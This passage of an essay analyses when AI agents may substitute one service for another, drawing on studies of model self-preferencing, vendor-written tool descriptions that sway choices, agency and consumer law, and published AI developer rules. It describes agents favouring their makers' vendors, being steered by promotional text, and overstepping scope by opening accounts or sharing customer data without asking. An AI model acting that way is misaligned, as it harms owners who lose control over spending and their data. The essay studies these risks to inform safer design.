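$$\text{bias}_m=\sum_{s} w_{m,s}\left(p_{m,s}-p_{\text{control},s}\right),$$

where $p_{m,s}$ is how often the model used its own company's services in job $s$, $p_{\text{control},s}$ is how often the unaffiliated models used those same services, and $w_{m,s}$ is the job's share of the model's outputs. If a Google model picks Google in 60% of its answers and the unaffiliated models pick Google in 45%, the bias is 15 percentage points.

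When the models wrote a single piece of code, six of the ten had a statistically significant bias toward their own company. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, at 18.8 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2. The researchers then ran seven of the affiliated models as agents that built a ten-file project, and all seven favoured their own company. The bias rose to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Nova Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slight bias against Google when writing a single piece of code but favoured it by 16.3 points as an agent.

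An owner who lets an agent pick one service may also get several others from the same company. Four of the ten files did jobs unrelated to the first file's, such as translating text in a project about passing messages between programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had used Google in the first file, Google's share of those four files was 90.3%. Some of that could be consistency, since developers often prefer a single supplier. But in matched comparisons, four of five affiliated models stuck to their own company 30 to 47 points more than unaffiliated models stuck to that same company.

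Catal and colleagues say that their results don't show intent. A model's training data might just contain more about its maker's products. A model can come to favour a product without being instructed to. In the extra-training experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues, about 3.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) full of one tool's description raised a small model's use of that tool from 0.6% to 12.8%, mostly in the first third of the training.

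Their study of interchangeable tools also found that list order strongly affected which tool a model chose. Models with no strong bias toward one tool tended to choose by position. Of the seven models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the weakest bias toward particular tools and the strongest toward particular positions in the list. Five of the models, from five different companies, mostly favoured and avoided the same tools. Switching to another company's model may therefore do little for a vendor that models tend not to choose, or for a user who would be better off with that vendor.

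Vendors can also influence the choice, because they usually write the descriptions that models read. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) required two small OpenAI models to call one tool from each pair, where the two tools differed in only one feature. Adding four kinds of empty praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. Adding a specification that someone could check did no better. When the two listings were identical, a tool's share was about 72 points higher when it was listed first than when it was listed second. In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second tool more often.

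Blankenstein and colleagues found little consistent effect from promotional wording, but they looked for correlations among 50 existing tools. Wang changed the wording and held everything else constant, which is better evidence that praise causes models to choose a tool, at least in small models.

Praise in a tool's description sometimes led models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. In one test, the user needed to email 120 people, and one of the two tools could reach only three recipients. GPT-5.4-nano never chose that tool when its description was plain, but chose it 20% of the time when the description was full of praise. When the task involved a 300 MB file and one tool accepted only 5 MB, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of wrong choices from 50% to 80%. GPT-5.4-mini did better, and neither model ever picked a tool that didn't support the required region or language.

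All three studies used models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models may read numbers more accurately, but that wouldn't necessarily make them more neutral when choosing between services that all work.

### Bias without a motive and paid placement

None of these experiments showed a vendor paying for a recommendation. Wang knows of no AI tool registry that sells positions in its list, though search engines have sold placement in their results for years. This matters because the duty of loyalty concerns conflicting interests, and an agent can strongly prefer a vendor without a conflicting interest causing that preference.

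The table applies the Restatement's two rules to the company running the AI agent, on the assumption that the company is a fiduciary, which *Hopcraft* makes uncertain.

| Why the agent favours a service | Section 8.02: benefit from a third party | Section 8.03: acting for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Habit from training data | Not if the vendor gives the company nothing | No |
| The vendor's praise, or its place in a list | Not if the vendor gives the company nothing | No |
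| The company owns the service | Probably not, since no third party pays | Yes, if the agent buys the service for the user |
| The vendor pays the company for placement | Yes | Only if the company also acts for the vendor |

A bookkeeper who always uses the same email service out of habit, or who is too easily persuaded by a brochure, isn't disloyal, though the owner can still complain about poor work. Section 8.02 clearly applies when a vendor pays the company to have its agent choose that vendor. The company would then need the user's informed consent, even if the vendor was a good choice.

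A company's own services are harder to classify. Suppose an agent built by a cloud company replaces the user's email service with the cloud company's own. Perhaps nobody there intended this, and the model learned it from the company's manuals. Section 8.03 contains no requirement of intent, and the company is still the seller in a deal that its own agent made for the user. On that reading, the company needs consent for the purchase whether or not anybody planned the preference. The argument is weaker if the agent only writes code that would work with the service and leaves the user to sign up. (OpenAI's published rules also bar its models from treating the company's revenue as a goal, but a model can favour a product without having any such goal.)

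A company can't claim ignorance for long either, because Section 8.06 covers facts that an agent should know. A developer that can measure its model's preference for the developer's own products, as Catal and colleagues did from outside, should know about that preference. The most useful fact to give the user is probably that the company behind the agent also owns the service.

### Whether disclosure is enough

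Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance. Each estimator got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. For half of the advisers who gained from high estimates, the researchers told the estimator about the conflict.

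Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, and their estimates were slightly higher than those of estimators who didn't know about it. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that some felt freer to mislead once the estimator had been warned.

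A language model may not feel freer to give biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, but the people who run it could. A company that has put "we may earn commission" in its terms may feel comfortable promoting its partners more aggressively. A model trained to increase sales could also learn to oversell when it has to disclose a conflict, because overselling works. Neither is an established finding about AI agents. The estimators' mistake is easier to apply to AI agents, because their users also have to guess how much to discount the advice they get.

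The estimators in the experiment were in an unusually hard position because they had no second adviser. An owner who learns that an agent's maker owns the new email service can refuse it or look for another. Disclosure is therefore worth keeping, but it helps only if the owner sees the notice and has time to act on it.

The surest way to address the problem Cain and colleagues raise is to remove the conflict of interest. The company can refuse commissions or pass them on to the user as a discount. This deals with paid placement but not with the influence of habit, praise or list order, which need technical fixes.

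Blankenstein and colleagues tested one such fix. A small model first removes the tools that can't do the job, and the software then picks at random from the rest. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, and it kept 89% of all the suitable tools. Picking at random spread the choices much more evenly across tools, but it is fair to the user only if the tools are interchangeable. An owner would not want a random pick between two email services if one costs $12 more, and certainly not if the instruction already names one.

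Wang proposes that registries randomise the order of tools, hide sales language from the model and list limits in separate fields. When numeric limits mattered, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time if the limits were in separate fields and the praise was removed, compared with 49% if the descriptions were ordinary text that praised the weaker tool. Telling the model about the conflict of interest was less reliable. In exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of five models chose the tool with the sales pitch by 26 to 34 percentage points, but most models still chose that tool more often. A general warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model.

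The value of showing alternatives depends largely on who sees them. When Catal and colleagues listed the competing services in some of their prompts, the models' bias did not reliably fall. A user with the same list could compare prices and choose. For the invoices, the agent might write: "Your email service is down. I can switch to one owned by the company that makes me, for $12 more, or to an independent one you already use, for $9 more." The harness should build that list from the firm's accounts and current prices, because a model that favours one service may leave out the others.

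## How other trades handle substitutions

Under agency law, an agent has to work out, case by case, what a particular owner would want. In some trades, the same few substitutions come up so often that lawmakers have written fixed rules for them. The rules for personal data, package holidays, deliveries of goods and prescription medicines differ on who may make a switch and who must be told. Only the data rule could apply directly to the invoice job, but the other three are useful models.

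### A data processor that brings in another company

Under data-protection law, the organisation that decides how to use personal data is the *controller*, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a *processor*. The firm with 400 invoices is the controller of its customer list, and its email service is a processor.

Under Article 28 (2016) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. If the authorisation is specific, the processor has to ask the controller to approve each company. If it is general, the processor doesn't have to ask each time, but it must tell the controller about any intended addition or replacement, which gives the controller "the opportunity to object".

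The duty arises whenever a new company comes in, even a cheaper and better one, because Article 28 has no exception for equivalent companies. The controller has to assess whether the new company offers sufficient guarantees, and has to keep reassessing it over time. National Law Review's *What's New EDPB's Draft Guidelines Controllers and Processors Under GDPR Part 2* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators, called this a "continuous obligation" in its 2020 draft guidelines.

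A processor can comply fully with Article 28(2) and still leave the controller with little power. SEQ Legal, in a commentary on the article, asks what counts as an opportunity to object. The article sets no period for objecting and doesn't specify whether an objection stops the change. The parties can settle both points in their contract, and the law firm BDK Advokati, in *Processing agreements*, recommends that the contract set out the process for changing processors. SEQ Legal also notes that a processor with general authorisation must announce changes but has no express duty to name the companies it started with. A controller that has never seen the original list will struggle to assess a change to it.

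### A tour company that changes a holiday

The EU's Package Travel Directive separates small changes from large ones. Article 11 lets a tour company change a package before the trip starts without the traveller's agreement if the change is insignificant, the contract reserves the right to make it, and the company tells the traveller clearly and prominently in a form the traveller can keep.

If a travel company has to significantly alter a main characteristic of a trip, or can't meet a special requirement it had agreed to, the traveller can accept the change or cancel without a fee. The traveller has the same choice if the price rises by more than 8%. The *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* quotes the directive's own example of a significant change, a drop in the quality or value of the travel services. The company is the first to judge whether a change is significant,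 and it has an obvious reason to say it isn't, though the 8% limit leaves it less room for judgment on price.

Article 11 is also the most specific of the four rules about what a question must contain. The company must state the proposed change, any effect on the price, any substitute trip on offer, a reasonable deadline for answering, and what happens if the traveller doesn't answer. National law determines the consequences of not answering, so they can differ by country.

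The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/1024* (2026) amends the package travel rules but leaves Article 11 alone. It takes a firmer line on silence in another place. If a company offers a voucher instead of a refund, the traveller has to accept it expressly, and the company can't infer acceptance. (Member states must apply the new rules from March 2029.)

### A seller whose carrier fails

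The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on commerce that American states enact in their own versions. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-614* covers sales of goods where, through no fault of either side, the agreed carrier becomes unavailable or the agreed manner of delivery becomes commercially impracticable. If a commercially reasonable substitute is available, the seller must offer it and the buyer must accept it.

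Of the four rules, only this one can oblige both sides to go along with a substitution. The subsection on delivery doesn't require the seller to ask first. The buyer can still argue that the substitute was unreasonable or that the original method hadn't failed, and a court would then decide.

The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the section, limits the rule to an "incidental matter" and contrasts two cases. In *Meyer v. Sullivan* (1919), a contract called for wheat to be loaded onto a Kosmos line steamer at Seattle, but the war stopped the line's sailings. The buyer could demand delivery at the warehouse on the line's loading dock instead. In *International Paper Co. v. Rockefeller* (1914), the contract was for spruce from a particular tract of land, and a fire destroyed the trees. The seller didn't have to find other spruce, because the source of the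 wood was essential to the agreement.

According to the comment, the wheat seller could also have insisted on the dock if the market had moved the other way. One reason for the rule may therefore be to stop whichever side regrets the price from using a missing ship as an excuse. An owner and an agent shouldn't have such opposed interests, so there is less reason to make the owner accept a substitute.

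### A pharmacist who supplies a different medicine

California's *Business and Professions Code Section 4073* lets a pharmacist replace a drug prescribed by brand name with one that has the same active ingredients, strength, quantity and dosage form, if it costs the patient less. The pharmacist must tell the patient and put the substitute's name on the label, unless the doctor orders otherwise. A doctor who wants only the brand must say so in advance, for example by writing "Do not substitute".

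A brand name on a prescription means "this or its equivalent" unless the doctor adds something. Under agency law, by contrast, naming a service normally rules out the others. The looser reading works in pharmacy because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already compared the products. It publishes its findings in a list called the Orange Book, which FDA's *Evaluation of Therapeutic Equivalence* (2026) describes as information and advice for state health agencies, prescribers and pharmacists. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Advances Generic Drug Competition With New Therapeutic Equivalence Guidance*, products on the list count as equivalent only if the FDA has found them equally safe and effective when patients use them as labelled.

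State rules on drug substitution vary a good deal. *Assessment of Variation in State Regulation of Generic Drug and Interchangeable Biologic Substitutions* (Sacks, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the laws in force in September 2019. For ordinary generics, 19 states required the pharmacist to substitute. Pharmacists had to notify the patient, whatever the packaging showed, in 31 states and Washington, DC, and had to get the patient's consent in seven states and Washington, DC.

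Rules are stricter for *biologics*, which are complex medicines such as insulin. A copy of a biologic, called a biosimilar, is close to the original but not identical. Federal law lets a pharmacist substitute a biosimilar "without the intervention of the health care provider" if the FDA has designated it interchangeable (quoted in *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*). Most states have added conditions. In California the pharmacist must tell the patient and, within five days of supplying the product, enter it in an electronic record that the doctor can open. In Virginia the patient can insist on the original (*Dispensing of interchangeable biosimilars permitted*). In 2021 Alabama required the prescriber to expressly authorise the switch (NACDS, *State Substitution Practices for Biological Drugs*, 2021).

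Commercial interests, as well as patient safety, motivated support for these conditions. The AARP Public Policy Institute (2022) reports that supporters included the manufacturers of brand-name biologics, who lose sales whenever a pharmacist substitutes another product.

### Where the four rules agree

| Rule | Trigger | Who judges the substitute | When the person hears | What the person can do |
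|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, specific authorisation | A new processor | The controller | Before the change | Refuse |
| GDPR, general authorisation | A new processor | The controller | Before the change | Object, with an effect that depends on the contract |
| Package travel, small change | An insignificant change | The tour company | Before the trip | Dispute that the change is small |
| Package travel, large change | A significant change to a main characteristic, an unmet special requirement, or a price rise over 8% | The traveller | Before the trip, with a deadline | Accept or cancel |
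| Commercial Code, section 2-614 | Failure of the agreed carrier or delivery method | The two sides, then a court | No set time | Dispute that the substitute is reasonable |
| California, generics | A prescription by brand name | State law sets the test, and the FDA publishes evaluations | Patient: with the medicine | Doctor can forbid it in advance |
| California, biologics | A prescription for a biologic | The FDA | Patient: no set time. Doctor: a record within five days | Doctor can forbid it in advance |

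The rules suggest that a supplier can switch with notice, or sometimes without it, when someone has already settled that the two things are equivalent. The supplier has to ask if the change affects a main characteristic of what the person agreed to. A middle option is notice with a right to object, which suits a customer who has accepted that suppliers will change but may have a reason to reject a particular one.

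Nobody designed the four rules to fit together, and the pattern has exceptions. The GDPR requires at least a notice for every new processor, however similar to the old one, presumably because a controller cares who holds the data even when the service is the same. Some states required a patient's consent to an ordinary generic, although a notice would be enough under the pattern.

### Who would write the list for software

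Pharmacy splits substitution between several parties. The FDA evaluates the products, the state decides when a switch is lawful, the doctor can veto it and the pharmacist makes the choice. An AI agent that decides two email services are equivalent and then picks one does both the evaluating and the choosing. That is risky because models tend to favour particular vendors, including their own makers.

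Most software services have no counterpart to the Orange Book. Blankenstein and colleagues had to assemble their own groups of interchangeable tools to measure bias between them. A public list would also be hard to maintain, because an email service can change its prices, data terms or the way it handles attachments from one month to the next.

The owner's standing permission can serve as a private list, though, and a private list is better for this purpose because it can name the job as well as the products. A service that is fine for invoices may be a poor choice for a newsletter to 50,000 people. The list can also mark some services "do not substitute".

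### What notices cost and whether anyone reads them

American states provide a rough natural experiment on duties to notify. Rome, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim found in *State Laws and Generic Substitution in the Year After New Generic Competition* that insured patients used generics only slightly less often in states that required consent or notification (81.1% of the time) than in other states (82.9%).

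The gap was larger for insulin. In *State Substitution Laws and Uptake of an Interchangeable Insulin Biosimilar*, Kwon, Sarpatwari and Dusetzina (2025) studied 487,281 prescription fills from before and after an interchangeable version of a popular insulin came on the market in November 2021, and scored each state on seven possible restrictions. The new product's share rose from almost nothing to 15.7% in states with fewer restrictions and to 8.9% in states with more. After adjustment, the difference was 7 percentage points.

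In states that required the pharmacist to notify the doctor within five days, the share was about 8 percentage points lower. In states that required notifying patients, the estimated share was 3.5 points lower, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. This isn't surprising, because 43 of the 48 states in the study had that requirement. States with strict laws may also differ in other ways, such as local prescribing habits. Kwon and colleagues saw only which product patients received, so they couldn't observe the substitutions themselves.

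The paperwork appears to discourage pharmacists from making substitutions. An AI agent can write a notice in a second, so this burden mostly disappears, and a designer has less reason than a state legislature to drop the duty to notify. Notices still take up the reader's limited attention. A developer could also recreate the pharmacist's problem by accident, by penalising an agent for each notice until it leaves the invoices unsent rather than switch tools and send a notice.

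Neither study measured whether doctors or patients read the notices. California's law on biologics presumes that an entry in the electronic record gives the doctor notice, whether or not the doctor opens it. That protects a pharmacist who made the entry, but it doesn't help a doctor who would have objected. The customer who won in *Hopcraft* hadn't read his loan documents, which is some reason to doubt that people read notices. One case is weak evidence about notices in general, but a designer would still be unwise to treat an unanswered notice as agreement to anything serious.

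### Variants B and C under the four rules

In variant B, the firm has already accepted the second email service as a processor, so the GDPR probably requires nothing new.

Under the package travel rule, whether the agent must ask depends on the size of the change. The switch adds $12, which is more than 8% of the price of any batch that normally costs less than $150, so the agent would have to ask before switching for those batches. For larger ones, it could just notify the owner, if the owner had allowed this in advance. An unfamiliar sender address might count as a drop in quality, and then the agent would have to ask even for a larger batch.

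Section 2-614 is the most favourable to switching. The email service, like the steamer at Seattle, is only the means of getting the bills to customers. But the comment requires "true commercial impracticability", and a ten-minute outage doesn't meet that standard. The failure must also be nobody's fault, so the agent couldn't rely on the rule if it sent 400 messages at once and the service suspended the account for it.

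California's pharmacy rule would block variant B because the substitute costs more, even if the owner had listed the two services as equivalent. If the substitute cost the same or less, the agent could switch and tell the owner. This is probably the best model for a standing permission, although a sensible owner might allow a few dollars extra.

Variant C does badly under all four. No list of equivalents includes the new vendor. Signing a new contract and giving the customer list to an unfamiliar company are significant changes that go well beyond a different manner of delivery.

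How the GDPR applies to variant C depends on who engages the vendor. If the company behind the AI agent handles the customer list for the firm, that company may itself be a processor and would need the firm's authorisation to pass the list on. If the agent is only the firm's own tool, the firm engages the vendor directly. Article 28(2) then doesn't apply, but the firm must still choose a processor with sufficient guarantees and have a binding contract with it. In either case, somebody at the firm should look at the vendor.

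Even with general authorisation, the notice has to describe an *intended* change, so the agent has to wait long enough for a person to read the message and reply before it goes ahead. Uploading the list two seconds after sending the notice leaves no opportunity to object.

The agent could model its question on Article 11: "Your email service has been down since 9. I can open an account with a new vendor for $20 a month and upload the customer list to it. If I haven't heard from you by 4 p.m., I'll leave the invoices unsent and tell you which ones." For variant B, with the owner's prior agreement, silence until 4 p.m. could reasonably mean "go ahead". For variant C, silence should mean no because the firm can't undo the upload. Silence also means no when a tour company offers a traveller a voucher.

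## What AI developers tell their models to do

The companies that train language models publish rules for how those models should behave, and some of these rules apply when an agent finds the email service down. The most specific are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes the behaviour that the company trains its models towards. OpenAI has since revised the Spec and published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026, but the 2025 text is still a useful template because it explains how a user and an agent can agree on limits before the work starts. Both versions describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes in both that the models people use do not yet fully follow them.

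### Whose instructions count

Each rule in the Spec and each message the model receives has a level of authority. Nobody can override a *root* rule. The next levels down are OpenAI's own system messages, the deployer (which OpenAI calls the "developer"), and the user, in that order. *Guidelines* rank lowest, and the model can drop them when the context suggests that the user wants something else.

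Text that a tool or web page returns has no authority unless someone higher up has delegated some to it. If the failed email service's error message recommends a partner company and includes a sign-up link, the agent can use that as information but not as permission to switch. This rule matters for substitutions because vendors write much of what an agent reads while choosing between them.

### Agreeing on a scope

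OpenAI accepts that an agent can't ask for confirmation at every step. The 2025 Spec therefore requires that the user and the model both understand what the model may do on its own, including how much time and money it may spend.

A product can have the scope built in, for example when a user selects an option to apply code changes automatically. The model can also propose a scope. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the model to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the model lists what it plans to do and asks for corrections. The list includes a total budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to finish, neither of which the user had mentioned.

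OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, and names five fields to include. It gives no completed example, so the entries below are only one way to fill them in for the invoices.

| Field | Possible entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | The named email service, the firm's second email service, any free formatting library | Allows variants A and B, excludes C |
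| `max_cost` | $20 more than usual | Covers the extra $12 in variant B |
| `latest_time` | 6 p.m. today | The agent stops then, even if some invoices are unsent |
| `tool_constraints` | Use the second service only if the named one has been down for an hour. Send the customer list to nobody else | Stops the agent switching during a ten-minute outage, and blocks variant C even if the new vendor is free |
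| `additional_details` | "Tell me if customers will see a different sender address" | Requires a notice in variant B |

The record has separate fields for money and time, but not for data recipients, legal terms, lock-in or quality. Those have to go under `tool_constraints` or in the free text, where they are harder to check with software. A harness can easily compare $12 with $20, but it can't easily determine whether the owner would accept a new vendor's terms on personal data. Anyone adapting the record for substitutions should probably add fields for who may receive data and what the agent must report afterwards.

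### No exceptions for good intentions

OpenAI says that once the scope is settled, the model must keep to it unless the user or the deployer explicitly changes it, even if the model thinks a step outside the scope would benefit the user. If the agent can't finish the job within the scope, or a wider scope would give a much better result, it should tell the user and ask for approval. An agent that finds a much cheaper email service halfway through the batch can therefore suggest it, but needs approval before switching.

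Agency law is more flexible in emergencies than a rule that strictly limits an AI agent to its stated scope. A bookkeeper who can't reach the owner could reasonably justify sending an urgent invoice through the firm's second service, but an AI agent whose scope covers only the named service would have to leave it unsent.

Although the strict rule will sometimes cost the owner money, it is a reasonable default for AI agents because a model's judgment of the user's best interest may be biased toward certain vendors, and the same model makes that judgment for many users. An owner who wants an emergency exception can write one into the scope, with a price limit and a list of services.

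The original scope can still be disputed. Another root rule is that the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, so "use the usual service" raises the same question for an AI agent as for a bookkeeper. When the user's goals are unclear and the model is acting in the world, OpenAI wants it to err on the side of caution and limit irreversible harm. That favours asking in variant B. The model can rely on a different rule in variant A, which is to assume that users have ordinary preferences and to avoid trivial questions.

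Variant C is outside any scope that doesn't mention new vendors, so the agent has to ask. The Spec also prohibits "resource acquisition" without explicit authorisation but doesn't define the term. It appears in a list with hacking, deception and self-modification, so OpenAI probably meant something more serious than an email account for $20 a month.

### Side effects and delegated work

In a separate rule, OpenAI tells the model to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. Examples include spending money, sending emails, expanding permissions, delegating to a sub-agent and making tool requests that contain sensitive user data. OpenAI also tells the model to consider whether it can trust both the tool and the party at the other end.

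Variant C involves several of these at once. It is also hard to reverse, and OpenAI prefers steps that the agent can undo itself to steps that the user has to undo. The owner may have to close the account in person, and nobody can undo sharing the customer list with the vendor.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, but the model considers archiving them safer because the user could then get them back. In the reply that OpenAI marks as compliant, the model proposes archiving and asks whether that sounds good, rather than archiving the emails and reporting them as deleted. So the model asks first even though the substitute is safer than what the user requested.

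The Spec's rules on delegation are harder to apply to vendors than to sub-agents. An agent that hands over work must ensure that "all sub-agents and third parties" operate under the same scope and respect later changes, including an order to stop. The agent can pass the record and any updates to a sub-agent, but an email company has its own terms of service and won't read the owner's terms. Agency law deals with this by separating subagents from ordinary service providers, a distinction the Spec doesn't make. A sensible reading is that the agent shouldn't give a vendor more data or freedom than the scope allows, which leaves a lot to the agent's judgment.

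The rule "Control and communicate side effects" is mostly about control. It suggests that the model document its actions when it plans something irreversible, but it doesn't specify when a permitted substitution needs a notice. If the scope allows both email services and doesn't mention reporting, an agent that uses the second one and reports only "400 invoices sent" has arguably complied with the rule, although the bookkeeper's duty to inform would require it to report more.

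### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI did this because models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

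Several of the additions apply to changing tools or vendors. Mowshowitz reports a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent that may not open accounts therefore can't have a second agent open one, or hide the sign-up in a script that the owner will run later. The model should also check with the user when an opportunity comes up that the user might want. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

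The new version also has a section on how models use context, such as earlier conversations and tool results. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the update, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, rather than decide silently. In the accompanying example, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

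That is close to variant C. The user gave the agent standing permission to pay bills, but that doesn't cover paying a new recipient, just as permission to email invoices shouldn't cover uploading the customer list to a new company. But it is an easy case, because changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about hard cases. An example like variant B, with a known service, a $12 difference and an owner who is slow to respond, would have been more useful.

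The phrase "state the assumption or ask" also leaves open whether the agent should give notice or request approval, though it rules out silence. An agent that uploads the list and then writes "I assumed you would accept a new vendor" has stated its assumption, but too late for the owner to do anything about it. For variant C, the agent has to infer from the bank example and the rule on side effects that it should ask beforehand.

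Cornelißen also reports that the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. An owner who approved the second email service during June's outage hasn't approved it for an outage in July. Agency law is slightly looser, because a principal's past silence can count in the agent's favour. A cautious designer would have the agent ask after the first outage whether to do the same every time, and record the answer.

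### A user who wants no notices

According to the changelog that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI moved "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. Users and deployers can override user-level rules, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that this requires an explicit instruction, whereas hints and context can override guidelines.

Suppose the owner writes, "Stop telling me about tool changes and just get the invoices out." Under the 2025 version, the owner could agree to a wide scope but could not switch off the rule. Under the new version, the owner can switch it off with an explicit instruction like this one. Ignoring every notice since June would not switch it off, because ignoring messages isn't an explicit instruction.

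The owner's message ends the notices, but it doesn't allow the agent to open accounts or spend more, because the rule is about controlling side effects as well as communicating them. Truthfulness is a separate default, so if the owner asks in August which companies hold the customer list, the agent should give the full answer.

Mowshowitz is sorry to see the rule demoted, although he reports an AI model's assessment that the move has no practical effect, given what users could already do. That seems about right for users, but the move matters more for deployers, whose instructions outrank the user's. A deployer can now explicitly switch off the rule for all its customers, who may never see the instruction. For example, a company that earns commission on new email accounts could tell its agent not to mention changes of vendor. Customers could still ask about a change, but they would have no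 reason to if they hadn't heard of it.

OpenAI's rule against pursuing revenue offers limited protection, because deployers can still have the model promote their own products. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a shop tells its agent not to mention other shops, and OpenAI treats steering the customer back to the shop's own goods as correct. This is reasonable when the customer knows the agent works for the shop. But an owner who uses an agent to run the firm's billing expects it to act in the firm's interest. A harness that reports every new vendor, regardless of the model's instructions, would protect that owner better.

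### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. The constitution has no equivalent of the scope record and leaves more of the decision about a substitution to the model.

The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. In the invoice example, the agent could ask about the second email service and lay out all 400 invoices while it waits. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

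Uploading the list to a new vendor doesn't destroy anything, so variant C falls outside a narrow reading of "destructive." The preference for reversible choices still applies, because the firm can't take the list back. A model that considers the purpose of the advice should therefore stop and ask, but the advice contains no explicit instruction to do so for new vendors or new recipients of data.

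In a passage about declining requests, Anthropic tells Claude not to deliver a watered-down result while pretending it is the full one. That would cover an agent that switched to an email service with no delivery records and didn't tell the owner. It would not cover a switch to a vendor that delivers every invoice, because the result is no worse and the owner's complaint is about the contract and the data. That case falls under Anthropic's more general principle that Claude should share relevant information by default. A deployer's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this principle, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, gives deployers some control over what the owner is told.

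### From rules to settings

A model can misread or ignore a rule, so products also have settings that the harness enforces. OpenAI (2026) describes controls that determine what its coding agent, Codex, can access, which systems it can interact with and when it needs human approval. These controls serve much the same purpose as the fields of the scope record.

Codex also lets users write rules that allow particular commands, forbid them or make Codex ask first. According to OpenAI's manual for developers, Codex splits a simple chain of commands into its parts, checks each one and applies the most restrictive result. A rule forbidding a sign-up command therefore still applies when an agent attaches that command to a harmless one in such a chain.

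The same principle makes it awkward to approve individual vendors when a broader rule requires Codex to ask. Stripe's command for connecting a provider can differ only in the name between an old vendor and a new one. An owner might write one rule requiring approval for any connection and another allowing the firm's second email service. Both rules match when the agent connects that service, so Codex follows the stricter one and asks anyway. It would be better to allow the known vendors by name and leave the rest to Codex's ordinary approval mode. Even then, a rule about commands may not cover a program that the agent has written to contact a new vendor directly. A limit on which websites the agent can reach would be more reliable.

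Asking a person isn't the only way to handle a request for approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a Codex setting in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of the *sandbox*, the restricted environment where the coding agent works. Users previously had to choose between frequent requests for approval and full access with much less oversight. (People who face many such requests may also start approving them without reading.)

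A reviewing agent may well catch a dangerous action, but it can't consent for the owner. If it approves variant C, the owner still hasn't heard about the new vendor or its terms. The reviewer may never see variant B, because a switch between two services the agent can already reach may not cross the boundary. The setting is a useful safety check, but a designer still needs another way to decide what to tell the owner.

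The same applies to *dots*, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Each has its own computer and works in the apps that the user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give dots goals and define what the agents may do on their own. The controls include Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act.

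An owner's advance instructions matter more for an always-on agent than for one the owner is watching, because an always-on agent may find the email service down at three in the morning. A rule for the invoices might read: "If our usual email service is down for an hour, use the second one and tell me. Never open an account or send customer data to a new company without asking me." Under this rule, the agent may go ahead with variant B and tell the owner, but it must ask before variant C.

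Without such a rule, an agent can't reliably tell what the owner wants from the list of connected apps. The owner may have connected the second email service only for newsletters, but the connection lets the agent use it for any task. A list of allowed tools has the same problem unless it also includes what each tool may be used for.

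## Choosing between silence, a notice and a question

An owner can't write a rule for every substitution, so an AI agent needs a way to decide the remaining cases. Long before language models, researchers were working on the similar problem of when software should step in to help and when it should check with the user first.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave the standard answer in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

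Horvitz chose between these by *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose that helping a user who wants help is better than doing nothing by an amount *b*, and that helping a user who doesn't want it is worse than doing nothing by an amount *c*. Acting is then the better choice when the probability that the user wants help is above

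$$p^*=\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

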